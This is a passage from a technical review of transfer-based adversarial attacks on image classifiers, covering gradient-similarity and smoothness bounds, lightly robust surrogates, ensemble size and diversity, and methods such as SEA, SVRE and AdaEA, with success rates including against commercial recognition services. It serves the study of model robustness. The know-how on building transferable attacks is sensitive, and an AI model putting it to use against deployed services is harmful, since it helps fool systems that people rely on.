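An invented example shows how similarity and smoothness interact. Let each model's average clean loss be 0.05, the lowest wrong-label loss be 5, and $\epsilon_2B$ be 2. For a smooth pair with $\beta\epsilon_2^2=0.1$, the bound limits transfer to 6.7% if the gradients are always perpendicular and 11.1% if they can coincide. For a rougher pair with $\beta\epsilon_2^2=0.8$, the limits are 12.7% and 50%. Perpendicular gradients therefore give a much weaker guarantee against transfer when the models are rough.

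Smoothness makes transfer depend more on gradient similarity because it shrinks the Taylor errors in both bounds, raising the lower bound and reducing the upper one. When $\beta=0$, the gradient at the clean image predicts the loss everywhere. Smoothness alone favours neither the attacker nor the defender. Yang and colleagues used it for defence, training ensembles of smooth models with dissimilar gradients so that an attack on one member would not transfer to the others. An attacker wants a smooth surrogate whose gradients resemble the target's.

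Both theorems describe the attack only through gradients at the clean image, as if it took one long step. Real attacks take ten or more steps and recompute the gradients at each one, so two models' gradients could differ at the start and align later. The Taylor error also grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so it is 16 times larger at a budget of 16/255 than at 4/255. The theory is therefore weakest at 16/255, the budget most experiments use. The constants $S_{\min}$, $S_{\max}$ and $\beta$ are extremes over all possible inputs, which nobody can measure for a deep network, so experiments report averages over ordinary images instead.

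### Why a little adversarial training helps

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that slightly robust surrogates, meaning models adversarially trained on very small perturbations, are especially good for targeted attacks. Models trained on larger perturbations lose this advantage, which is odd if robustness itself is what helps. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) also used a slightly robust surrogate, a ResNet-50 trained with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.01. A standard targeted attack using this surrogate made Swin, a transformer, predict the chosen label for 23.2% of images, and the paper's own attack raised this to 41.6%.

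Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explained the pattern as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. They started from Yang and colleagues' lower bound and replaced the smoothness constant with one that is easier to estimate. It is based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose largest eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves at an image:

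$$\bar\sigma_F=\sup_{(x,y)\sim D}\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2\,\ell_F(x,y)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of ordinary images. The lower bound has the same form, but $\bar\sigma_F$ replaces $\beta$ in $d_F$, $\bar\sigma_G$ replaces $\beta$ in $d_G$, and $S_{\min}$ is the lowest similarity on ordinary images only. A smoother surrogate has a smaller $\bar\sigma_F$, which raises $d_F$ and therefore the guaranteed transfer rate.

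The change makes the bound easier to connect to experiments but leaves a gap in the proof. The Taylor step needs the curvature to be bounded everywhere between the clean and altered images, but $\bar\sigma_F$ covers only ordinary images. If the loss curves more sharply just outside the data, the bound can fail. The bound also remains vacuous at low gradient similarity, for the same reason as before. The explanation therefore rests mainly on the experiments, and the bound is useful as a guide to what to measure.

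Adversarial training smooths a model because it minimises the clean loss plus the largest increase in loss that a perturbation of the permitted size can cause. Near a training image that the model has learned well, the gradient is close to zero, so this increase is about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\delta\|^2$. Training the model to keep it small reduces the curvature $\lambda_{\max}$, and allowing larger perturbations penalises curvature more heavily.

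Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with a range of perturbation sizes and measured their smoothness and the similarity of their gradients to those of ordinary targets. As perturbation size increased, smoothness improved quickly at first, then levelled off because the models were already very smooth. Gradient similarity fell gradually throughout. A small perturbation therefore gains most of the smoothness with little loss of similarity, while a large one only reduces similarity further.

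The clearest published figures on the dose, meaning the Euclidean length of the training perturbations, come from attacks on three commercial image-recognition services. The surrogates were ResNet50 models trained on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The table shows untargeted success rates.

| Surrogate | AWS, 8/255 | AWS, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 |
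|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.4% | 13.4% | 30.0% | 53.8% | 18.6% | 52.2% |
| Dose of 1 | 9.6% | 24.0% | 38.2% | 60.4% | 35.0% | 82.6% |
| Dose of 5 | 7.8% | 16.0% | 22.2% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 60.0% |

The small dose did best in all six columns. The large dose did worse than no adversarial training on every service at an attack budget of 8/255, but did about as well or somewhat better at 16/255. The best dose therefore depends on the attack budget, and Zhang and colleagues found that it also varies between datasets.

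### What turns the gradients away

Zhang and colleagues think the gradients diverge because adversarial training changes the data the model learns from. Adversarial examples are not quite natural images, so a model trained on them learns a slightly different task from a target trained on ordinary photographs. If they are right, other changes to the training data should have the same effect.

They tested this with four common kinds of data augmentation. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match, cutout blanks out part of the image, and label smoothing changes "certainly a cat" to "probably a cat". On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet18 surrogate had an average gradient similarity of 0.141 with an ordinary VGG16 target. Cutout, which leaves the labels unchanged, reduced this to 0.103. The three methods that change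 the labels reduced it more, to 0.047 for label smoothing, 0.036 for CutMix and 0.035 for mixup. Adversarial training with a dose of only 0.01 left the similarity almost unchanged at 0.139.

Similarity also depends on how the target was trained. An adversarially trained VGG16 target had a similarity of 0.131 to an ordinary surrogate and 0.178 to an adversarially trained one. Success rates differed far more. Against a VGG16 trained with a dose of 0.05, untargeted examples succeeded 22.5% of the time when they came from an ordinary surrogate and 69.6% when they came from a surrogate with matching training. Adversarial training makes a surrogate less similar to ordinary targets and more similar to robust ones, so the right dose also depends on which kind of target the attacker expects.

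The team also looked for training methods that improve smoothness without changing the data, including sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for flat weights, and Jacobian regularisation, which penalises a model when its raw outputs change quickly with the pixels. Jacobian regularisation gave much smoother models than SAM, but SAM raised the similarity with the ordinary VGG16 slightly more, to 0.196 versus 0.185. Using both raised it to 0.219.

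The next table gives the average success rate of untargeted attacks against four convolutional models on each dataset. The surrogates were ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 models on ImageNette, each trained from three random starting points.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ImageNette, 4/255 | ImageNette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 93.8% | 11.3% | 59.1% |
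| Heavy CutMix | 13.1% | 30.4% | 5.2% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial training | 57.0% | 96.8% | 16.6% | 97.1% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 74.2% | 98.7% | 26.5% | 94.8% |
| SAM | 75.9% | 99.9% | 19.5% | 86.2% |
| SAM and Jacobian | 81.0% | 99.9% | 33.0% | 96.8% |

With the architecture held fixed, changing the training method changed success rates by tens of points. CutMix slightly improved accuracy on new images but severely reduced transfer, which suggests that surrogates shouldn't be chosen by accuracy. On ImageNette, SAM did better than adversarial training at 4/255 but 11 points worse at 16/255, which would make sense if smoothness matters more over longer distances.

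The correlations on CIFAR-10 fit that reading. When the budget increased from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation across surrogates between gradient similarity and success fell from 0.86–0.92 to 0.59–0.82, depending on the target, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.42–0.61 to 0.70–0.77. This is consistent with the Taylor error, since the gradient at the clean image is a good approximation only where the gradient changes little. On ImageNette, smoothness also predicted success better at the larger budget, but similarity remained the better predictor of the two.

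Together, gradient similarity and smoothness accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer success, depending on the target, dataset and budget. These figures probably exaggerate how well the two properties would predict transfer from a new kind of surrogate, because they come from a limited set of training methods. Many of these are the same method at different strengths, and each method changes more than smoothness and similarity.

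*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no such relationship among defended models. The study ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, took one from each tenth of the ranking and used it to attack the others with nine attacks. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success rate was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Still, it suggests that robustness is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate when surrogate and target are both heavily defended. This doesn't contradict the small-dose result, which compares ordinary surrogates with slightly robust ones against mostly undefended targets.

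Training may also explain part of the uneven transfer between architecture families. Vision transformers are usually trained with heavy augmentation, which should make their gradients less similar to those of other models. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, examples from a standard ViT-B/16 fooled six convolutional targets, some of them adversarially trained, 23.8% to 50.0% of the time. Examples from a ViT-B/16 trained with SAM fooled them 40.5% to 75.2% of the time, even though that model was less accurate. The SAM model also had no large-scale pre-training or heavy augmentation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAM.

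### From one surrogate to an ensemble

The bounds are for a single surrogate, but an ensemble that averages its members' losses can be treated as one. Its gradient is the mean of its members' gradients, and its smoothness constant is at most the average of their constants. The remaining step is to find how similar the mean gradient is to the target's gradient.

Suppose $n$ members have gradients of equal length, which we can set to 1. Each has cosine $c$ with the target's gradient and cosine $r$ with every other member's. The mean gradient then reaches a distance $c$ in the target's direction, exactly as far as each member does alone. But the mean is shorter than 1, because the parts on which the members disagree partly cancel. Its squared length is the average of all $n^2$ products between members, of which $n$ equal 1 and the other $n(n-1)$ equal $r$:

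$$\|\bar g\|^2=\frac{n+n(n-1)r}{n^2}=\frac1n+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)r$$

Dividing $c$ by the length gives the cosine between the mean gradient and the target's:

$$\cos(\bar g,\,g_{\text{target}})=\frac{c}{\sqrt{\frac1n+\left(1-\frac1n\right)r}}$$

If four members each have $c=0.2$, about the similarity of the SAM-trained ResNet18 to VGG16, the ensemble's cosine with the target is 0.25 when the members are fairly alike ($r=0.5$) and 0.35 when $r=0.1$. With four identical members ($r=1$), it would stay at 0.2. For a short step of fixed length, the target's loss rises in proportion to this cosine, so the ensemble with $r=0.1$ raises it almost 40% faster than the one with $r=0.5$.

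The benefit of adding members also levels off sooner when they are similar. As $n$ grows, the cosine approaches $c/\sqrt r$, so even infinitely many members with $r=0.5$ would reach only 0.28, which is less than four members reach with $r=0.1$.

Dissimilar members help only if each stays as similar to the target. In the example, if reducing $r$ from 0.5 to 0.1 also reduced $c$ from 0.2 to below about 0.144, the diverse ensemble would be worse. The same trade-off applies when adding a single model. Three members with $c=0.2$ and $r=0.5$ have a joint cosine of 0.245 with the target. Adding a fourth whose gradient is orthogonal to those of the target and the other members lowers it to 0.227. Random noise would count as very diverse by this measure but would be useless as a member.

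Improving one surrogate can also increase transfer more than adding others. In Zhang and colleagues' targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, examples made on one ordinary ResNet18 caused DenseNet121 to predict the chosen label for 36.4% of images. The rate rose to 53.4% when they attacked an ensemble of copies saved while training that ResNet18 further at a high learning rate. A single surrogate trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation reached 64.5%.

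The formula still holds when the cosines differ, if $c$ and $r$ are taken as averages, but it requires gradients of equal length. Real ensemble members often have gradients of different lengths, as in Mahmood and colleagues' mixed ensemble. Most attacks also use only the sign of the mean gradient, which changes its direction further. Even the diverse ensemble's 0.35 is too low for the lower bound to guarantee any transfer, so the formula gives the direction of diversity's effect but not how many more images will fool the target.

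An attacker can measure $r$ on the models they hold, but $c$ depends on the gradient of a target they cannot see. Zhang and colleagues compare training methods on the attacker's own models and argue that the results should carry over to the target because angles between gradients obey the triangle inequality. At the similarities they measured, the inequality puts almost no constraint on the angle to the target. A cosine of 0.141 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, and if two models are each 82 degrees from a third, the angle between them could be anything from 0 to 164 degrees. The better evidence is that SAM improved gradient similarity both within one architecture and between ResNet18 and VGG16. An attacker can run the same kind of check by leaving one model out of the ensemble and treating it as the target, but the accuracy of the resulting estimate of $c$ depends on how closely that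 model resembles the real target.

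## Ensemble size and the diversity of members

The cosine formula favours members whose gradients differ, but it describes one short step towards one target. Yao and colleagues ask how far an image crafted on a whole ensemble falls short of the best image the attacker could have made. They judge an image by its population loss $R(x)$, the expected loss over all possible models from the overfitting analogy, here computed with the ordinary loss ℓ so that the attacker wants it to be high. Let $x^*$ be the altered image with the highest $R$ within the perturbation budget. The transferability error of any other image $x$ is

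$$TE(x)=R(x^*)-R(x)$$

The transferability error is never negative, and a smaller error is better for the attacker. But it is measured relative to what the budget allows, so if the budget is too tight for any permitted image to fool many models, even the unaltered photograph has a small error.

### Vulnerability and diversity

The main theorem covers a classifier that outputs a single number, with +1 and −1 as the two labels, and uses the squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$. The average squared distance from the correct label equals the squared distance of the average output plus the variance of the outputs. Writing $\bar f(x)$ for the average output over the population gives

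$$TE(x)=R(x^*)-\underbrace{(\bar f(x)-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}}-\underbrace{\text{Var}_f\,f(x)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

The first term is constant for a given image and budget. Vulnerability is high when the models are wrong on average, and diversity is high when their outputs on that image are spread out.

Suppose the population has only four models and the correct label is +1, so a negative output means a model is fooled. The table compares two altered versions of the same photograph.

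| | Outputs of the four models | Models fooled | Vulnerability | Diversity | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 4 | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Image B | −1, −1, 0.6, 0.6 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 2.08 |

Image B has the higher average loss and therefore the lower transferability error, but it fools half as many models. The squared loss weights two confident mistakes so heavily that they outweigh two correct answers. So a lower transferability error doesn't guarantee a higher success rate.

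Diversity in this theorem is also a property of an image and a population of models, not of the attacker's ensemble. Choosing different surrogates changes this diversity only if the attack then produces a different image. Yao and colleagues take the theorem to mean that attackers should pick members that are both strong and diverse, which is plausible but needs further argument. They suggest that models with very different outputs probably have different gradients too, and leave that link to future work.

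They also say that an attacker cannot maximise vulnerability and diversity together. This trade-off comes from bounds on the outputs, not from the equation alone, since images A and B have the same vulnerability but different diversity. If the outputs must lie between −1 and 1 and their average is $m$, their variance is at most $1-m^2$. As an attack pushes $m$ from 1 down to 0, vulnerability rises from 0 to 1 and diversity can rise with it. As $m$ falls further, vulnerability keeps rising, but the limit on diversity also falls. At $m=-1$, vulnerability reaches its maximum of 4 and diversity is zero, because every model is confidently wrong.

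### A bound for members that are not independent

Yao and colleagues then bound the transferability error. If the attack has found the image with the highest ensemble loss, that loss is at least as high as the ensemble loss of $x^*$. The transferability error is then at most twice the largest gap, over all images, between the ensemble loss and the population loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this leads to

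$$TE(x)\le 4\,C_N+\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of members, β the largest possible loss, α any constant above 1, and $\gamma=\alpha/(\alpha-1)$.

The complexity term $C_N$ adapts a standard tool of learning theory, Rademacher complexity:

$$C_N=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_x\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\ell(f_i(x),y)\Big]$$

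Each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which splits the members at random into two groups. $C_N$ is large if, for most splits, some image fools the +1 members but not the −1 members. In that case, fooling some members is weak evidence that an image will fool the rest. For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that $C_N$ is at most proportional to the product of the layers' weight sizes divided by $\sqrt N$. Quadrupling the number of members halves that limit, and smaller weights also reduce it. However, members with very different weaknesses are easier to separate with a single image, so diversity can loosen this part of the bound.

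The other new quantity, the Hellinger integral $H_\alpha$, measures dependence between members by comparing the joint distribution of their weights with the distribution they would have if they were independent. It equals 1 for independent members and grows as they become more dependent. Independent members can still lack diversity. For example, two ResNet-50s trained with the same recipe from separate random initializations can be independent draws and behave almost identically.

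The bound is loose even without its complexity term. With independent members, α = 2 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about $13\beta/\sqrt N$. The transferability error can never exceed β, so the bound is uninformative for ensembles of fewer than 171 members. The most favourable α lowers this threshold to 92.

Dependence between members loosens the bound. Yao and colleagues consider a simplified case in which $k$ of the $N$ members have fixed weights and the others vary freely. The fixed members add $18\beta^2(k/N)\ln t$ under the square root, where $t$ is the number of possible weight settings for one model. If $k$ is a constant share of $N$, the bound never shrinks to zero. A network with ten million 32-bit weights has a $\ln t$ of about 220 million, so by this estimate a single fixed member would make the bound useless for any ensemble of fewer than about four billion models. The true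 penalty may be smaller, since the estimate is an upper limit.

What remains is qualitative advice. Yao and colleagues recommend more surrogates, more diverse surrogates and, where the attack overfits, simpler ones.

### The test on 54 small models

To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 models on each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The six designs were three fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers and three convolutional networks with one to three convolutional layers. They trained each design with every combination of three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. On each dataset, they attacked a ResNet-18 using MI-FGSM with 20 steps instead of the usual ten.

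As the theory predicts, success and vulnerability rose together during the attack. Diversity mattered much less, because the variance of the outputs was about a tenth of the loss. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the variance first rose and then fell, as expected with bounded outputs. On CIFAR-10, it rose throughout for the fully connected networks. For the convolutional networks, it rose under strong weight decay and fell under weak decay.

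In a second experiment, the team enlarged the ensemble step by step to 18 models, and success against the ResNet-18 rose on all three datasets. Diversity also rose on the two simpler datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it sometimes fell and was about 100 times smaller than vulnerability. The prediction about ensemble size therefore held, but the one about diversity got little support. The result on size is partly confounded because the team added the fully connected networks first and the convolutional ones last. The later members were more similar to the convolutional target, which would have raised success at any ensemble size.

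The evidence on simpler members is mixed. A moderate cap on the size of the weights worked best, leaving average accuracy under attack at 77.9%, compared with 92.1% under the tightest cap and 80.5% under the loosest. On ImageNet, MI-FGSM's success rate against ViT-B/16 rose from 37.3% to 39.0% after fine-tuning shrank the weights of three surrogates. But on CIFAR-100, the surrogates with the least weight decay transferred best. The advice to simplify members applies only to those complex enough to cause overfitting, and the theory gives no way to identify them in advance.

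### From one surrogate to 64

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that introduced ensemble attacks in 2016, tested much larger ensembles of full-sized networks in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on from a pool of 64 pre-trained ImageNet classifiers, up to the full pool. The seven target models, none of them in the pool, included Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt.

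The attacks were targeted, with cat, car, ship, deer and bird as the chosen labels, 100 images from the NIPS 2017 set and a budget of 8/255. Each ran for 40 steps, using the common weakness attack of Chen and colleagues combined with random changes to the image's frequency components. The results fitted a simple formula for the attack success rate (ASR) with $T$ surrogates:

$$\text{ASR}=a\log T+C$$

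Every doubling of the ensemble thus adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 surrogates to 4 helps as much as going from 32 to 64, though the second step takes 32 extra models. Liu and colleagues (2024) report that the slope $a$ was the same for targets that shared an architecture, while $C$ also varied with the settings and the chosen label. The formula must fail for large enough ensembles, since no success rate exceeds 100%. For an untargeted version, the team cut the budget to 2/255 because success would otherwise have reached that ceiling too soon.

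The law fits the data fairly well but not closely, with mean squared errors between 0.0023 and 0.0040 on a scale from 0 to 1, or typical misses of about 5 to 6 percentage points. It also held for defended classifiers, where enlarging the ensemble raised attack success by more than 20% against adversarially trained models and by more than 30% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model.

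With few surrogates, success varied widely depending on which models were drawn. Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore call the law a statistical result. It describes the average random ensemble, and an attacker with four surrogates may do much better or worse than that average.

The make-up of the pool probably explains some of this variation. Only 11 of the 64 surrogates use self-attention, so a random ensemble of four has a 46% chance of containing no transformer or hybrid, compared with about 3% for an ensemble of 16. Larger ensembles in this experiment were therefore also more mixed, and the fitted slope combines the effects of size and architecture. An experiment that enlarged the ensemble while keeping the ratio of families fixed could separate the two effects.

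The study's theorem does not explain the logarithmic law. It assumes independent surrogates and shows that the gap between the attacker's loss and the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. A 224-by-224 colour image has about 150,000 of them, so at $T=64$ the formula gives a gap of nearly 1,200, whereas the losses in the experiments were roughly between 0 and 10. The result is informative only for ensembles far larger than anyone has used. The researchers treat it as a sign that the attack converges, not as a derivation of the law.

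The choice of attack algorithm can matter as much as doubling the ensemble's size several times. Adding the frequency changes to the common weakness attack raised success against Swin-v2 from 44% to 65% for the chosen label "car" and from 36% to 62% for "ship". The logarithmic law appeared only for attacks that limit disagreement between the members' gradients. Plain MI-FGSM also improved with ensemble size, but performed worse.

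### Drawing a few members at each step

A large ensemble is slow and needs a lot of memory because every step computes a gradient through every member. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this extra time and memory with the selective ensemble attack (SEA). At each step, SEA draws a few models at random from a larger pool and averages only their outputs. The momentum term carries earlier gradients forward, so the final image still reflects many models.

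The main pool contained 20 convolutional networks. The eight targets were two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and four defended models. The attacks took ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows average untargeted success with MI-FGSM and with PGN, an attack that penalises steep gradients to end in a flat region.

| Surrogates | Models per step | MI-FGSM | PGN |
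|---|---|---|---|
| The same four throughout | 4 | 72.6% | 92.9% |
| SEA, four drawn from 20 | 4 | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| All 20 | 20 | 93.2% | 97.6% |

With MI-FGSM, SEA achieved about three quarters of the gain from using all 20 models, with a fifth of the computation. Varying the models across steps can evidently replace much of the variety within a step. Four other, more elaborate ensemble attacks, each limited to four fixed surrogates, averaged between 73.2% and 80.4%.

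The benefit of a larger pool depends heavily on the attack. Using all 20 models instead of four added 20.6 points to MI-FGSM but only 4.7 to PGN, which had less room to improve. PGN with four surrogates did about as well as MI-FGSM with 20, so searching for flat regions can replace many extra models. However, PGN on four models took 194 minutes for the 1,000 images, while MI-FGSM took about five.

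Yang and colleagues (2025) also varied the pool from 4 to 40 models while still drawing four per step. Success rose quickly up to about 20 models and more slowly after that. They attribute the slowdown to saturation, but it could still fit the logarithmic law. A logarithmic curve would flatten in much the same way, because going from 4 models to 20 is 2.3 doublings and going from 20 to 40 is only one.

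Two features of the experiment may also make the slowdown look more like saturation than it is. Success with 20 models was already close to 90%, which left little room for improvement. And an attack that draws four random models at each of ten steps cannot use all of a large pool. By the paper's formula, an attack uses about 18 different models on average from a pool of 20 and about 26 from a pool of 40, so doubling the pool increased the number of models used by less than half.

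The members' gradients do not seem redundant enough to explain an early plateau. Yang and colleagues (2025) measured an average cosine of about 0.006 between members' gradients in a small ensemble. If members of a larger pool are as dissimilar, and each is equally similar to the target, then by the cosine formula averaging 40 gradients instead of 20 should still raise the mean gradient's cosine with the target's gradient by about a third.

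### One family or several

In the SEA paper, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared single-family and mixed ensembles. They built a four-member ensemble from each of four convolutional families, ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and DPN (dual-path networks), and a fifth with one member from each family. Two of their eight targets, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, were also members of the VGG and DenseNet ensembles, so the last column below leaves them out and averages over the other six, two transformers and four defended models. The attack was MI-FGSM with all four members at every step.

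| Ensemble | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average of six targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four VGGs | 45.4% | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| Four ResNets | 51.2% | 51.3% | 65.6% |
| Four DPNs | 55.0% | 54.8% | 67.4% |
| Four DenseNets | 58.3% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| One of each | 59.2% | 60.4% | 71.9% |

The mixed ensemble came first, but it beat the DenseNets by only 2 points, whereas the gap between the best and worst single families was almost 15. It also led the DenseNets by 2 points with TI, an attack that smooths the gradient so that the adversarial example depends less on exact pixel positions. Mixing convolutional families therefore mainly helps an attacker who doesn't know which family transfers best. With MI-FGSM, an attacker who picked one of the four families at random would average 64.5%, about 7 points less than with the mixture.

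The researchers started with three convolutional networks (ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11) and used SEA to add a fourth model, either another convolutional network or a transformer. Adding a transformer made a much larger difference.

| Fourth member | MobileNet-v2 | DPN-131 | DeiT-B | PiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 94.7% | 58.8% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 97.5% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
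| DenseNet-201 | 96.9% | 97.3% | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| ViT-B | 97.1% | 95.9% | 84.4% | 77.9% |
| CaiT-S | 96.8% | 96.1% | 93.8% | 84.0% |

DeiT-B and PiT-B are transformer targets. Adding a fourth convolutional network raised success on DeiT-B by 5 to 8 points, while adding a transformer instead raised it by 26 to 35. Choosing the transformer over the convolutional network lowered success on the convolutional targets by at most 1.6 points. Because ensemble size is the same in the last four rows, this is good evidence that adding a new architecture family can help more than adding another member of a family already in the ensemble. Some of the largest gain may come from the similarity between CaiT and DeiT, which were designed by the same research group and have similar training recipes.

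### Variety without new architectures

An attacker can also build an ensemble from a single network. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training*, Li, He and colleagues saved copies of a ResNet-18 during 100 epochs of training. They discarded copies with low validation accuracy and favoured those with the smallest gap between training and validation accuracy, a sign of little overfitting. On ImageNet, with I-FGSM at 16/255, the selected checkpoints fooled four convolutional targets 89.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% for a plain ensemble of two convolutional networks and two transformers. On transformer targets they did slightly worse than that ensemble, at 33.3% versus 37.6%. Adding checkpoints from a small vision transformer gave 91.1% on convolutional targets and 61.8% on transformers. The method used far more members than the four-model baseline,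 but in a CIFAR-10 comparison with equal numbers, 40 ResNet-18 checkpoints reached 99.9% and 40 fully trained models of four architectures reached 98.2%. On ImageNet's convolutional targets, selecting checkpoints by accuracy gap beat two kinds of random selection by 8 and 21 points, so the advantage may owe as much to less overfitted members as to their variety.

Another option is to keep the same members and vary their weights in the average. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for text classifiers, which it attacks by replacing words with synonyms. It generates many random weight vectors for four surrogates and selects a varied set with a determinantal point process, a sampling method that favours items unlike one another. The probability of picking a set is proportional to the determinant of the matrix of dot products between its vectors, which equals the squared volume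 they span. With two surrogates, for example, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a determinant of 0.64, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have one of 0.01, so the process is 64 times as likely to pick the first pair. The attack crafts texts under each selected weight vector and keeps the ten that score best on the surrogates.

The varied weights contributed little on AG, a news dataset. Against the language model BERT, the full method succeeded on 58.8% of texts and plain random weights on 57.3%. On Yelp reviews, random weights succeeded on 89.7% of texts. The paper reports two figures for the full method, 99.1% in this comparison and 93.0% in its main results, so the gain was either 9.4 or 3.3 percentage points. The attacker may try all ten texts on the target and needs only one to succeed, so these rates don't measure pure transfer in the sense used for images.

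## When the members' gradients conflict

The mean-gradient formula implies that disagreement between members helps the attacker by cancelling the parts on which their gradients differ, but this can also cancel the part the attacker needs. For example, two members might have gradients of (3, 1) and (−3, 1) for their ordinary losses on a two-pixel image. An untargeted attack on the ensemble then moves along their mean, (0, 1). If the target's gradient points the same way, averaging raises the cosine with it from 0.32 for either member alone to 1. But if the target's gradient is (1, 0), averaging lowers the cosine from 0.95 for the first member alone to zero.

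A different problem arises when one member's large gradients dominate the mean. Suppose member A has the gradient (10, −4), member B has (1, 2), and the target's gradient is the same as B's. The mean is (5.5, −1), so a sign-based attack raises the first pixel and lowers the second. This changes the target's loss by about 1 − 2 = −1 per unit of step, so the attack lowers the target's loss even though B's gradient matches the target's exactly. If both gradients were rescaled to length 1, the mean would be about (0.69, 0.26), and the attack would raise both pixels and increase the target's loss by about 3 per unit of step. Something similar probably happened when Mahmood and colleagues attacked an equally weighted ensemble on CIFAR-10 and rarely fooled its transformer member.

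Gradients cancel more as the ensemble grows. Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the mean gradient after ten steps of MI-FGSM and found that it shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew from one member to 30. They suspect that the gradients of ordinary models point in roughly random directions, which alone would shrink the mean of 30 equally long gradients to 18% of one member's length. Although they describe the result as a complete stall, a short gradient moves the pixels as far as a long one, because MI-FGSM rescales every gradient and then uses only the signs. Any harm must therefore come from the mean gradient's direction, and MI-FGSM still transferred much better with 20 models than with four.

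### Disagreement as noise

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argued in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* that variance between the members' gradients leads the attack to a poor solution that overfits the ensemble. Their attack, SVRE, adapts a training method that reduces the noise from computing gradients on one random data point at a time.

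Each outer step of SVRE begins by computing the ensemble's gradient $g^{\text{ens}}_t$ at the current image $x_t$. The attack then makes a copy of the image and moves the copy through $M$ inner steps. At each inner step it picks one member $k$ at random and computes

$$\tilde g_m=\nabla\ell_k(\tilde x_m)-\big(\nabla\ell_k(x_t)-g^{\text{ens}}_t\big)$$

where $\tilde x_m$ is the copy and $\ell_k$ the ordinary loss of member $k$. The bracket is the difference between that member's gradient and the ensemble's at the starting image. Subtracting it leaves the ensemble's gradient plus any change in the member's own gradient since the start. In the first example above, suppose the first member's gradient drifts from (3, 1) to (3.5, 0.5). SVRE then uses (0, 1) + (0.5, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5), and the large disagreement over the first pixel drops out. The attack adds up these corrected gradients with momentum,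 discards the copy and uses the total to move the real image by one step.

Xiong and colleagues tested SVRE on four convolutional networks at a budget of 16/255, using three as surrogates and the fourth as the target. SVRE raised the average success rate across the four targets from 62.8% to 79.0% with I-FGSM and from 84.1% to 93.6% with MI-FGSM. With all four networks as surrogates, it raised MI-FGSM's success rate against three adversarially trained networks from 44.0% to 54.2%.

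SVRE's advantage over the plain ensemble attack may come from its inner loop rather than from variance reduction. With four members, the inner loop takes 16 steps of 1.6/255 each, enough to move a pixel to the edge of the budget, so each outer step uses gradients from many different versions of the image. SVRE's correction removes the noise from drawing one member at a time, but the plain attack has no such noise because it uses every member at every step. SVRE also uses the same members as the plain attack, so it can't bring their mean gradient closer to that of all possible models.

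The inner loop also makes SVRE compute nine times as many gradients as the plain attack. To test whether extra computation alone would help, Xiong and colleagues ran plain MI-FGSM for more steps, and its transfer got worse. This rules out extra steps as the reason SVRE works better, but it doesn't show whether an inner loop without the correction would have worked as well.

### Reweighting members and filtering pixels

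*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaEA, an attack designed for ensembles that mix convolutional networks and transformers. AdaEA changes the plain attack in two ways.

The first change gives more weight to members whose gradients work on the others. At each step, AdaEA makes a trial image from each member's gradient alone. Let $s_{k,i}$ be member $k$'s loss on the trial image made with member $i$'s gradient. Member $i$ gets the score

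$$\rho_i=\frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}$$

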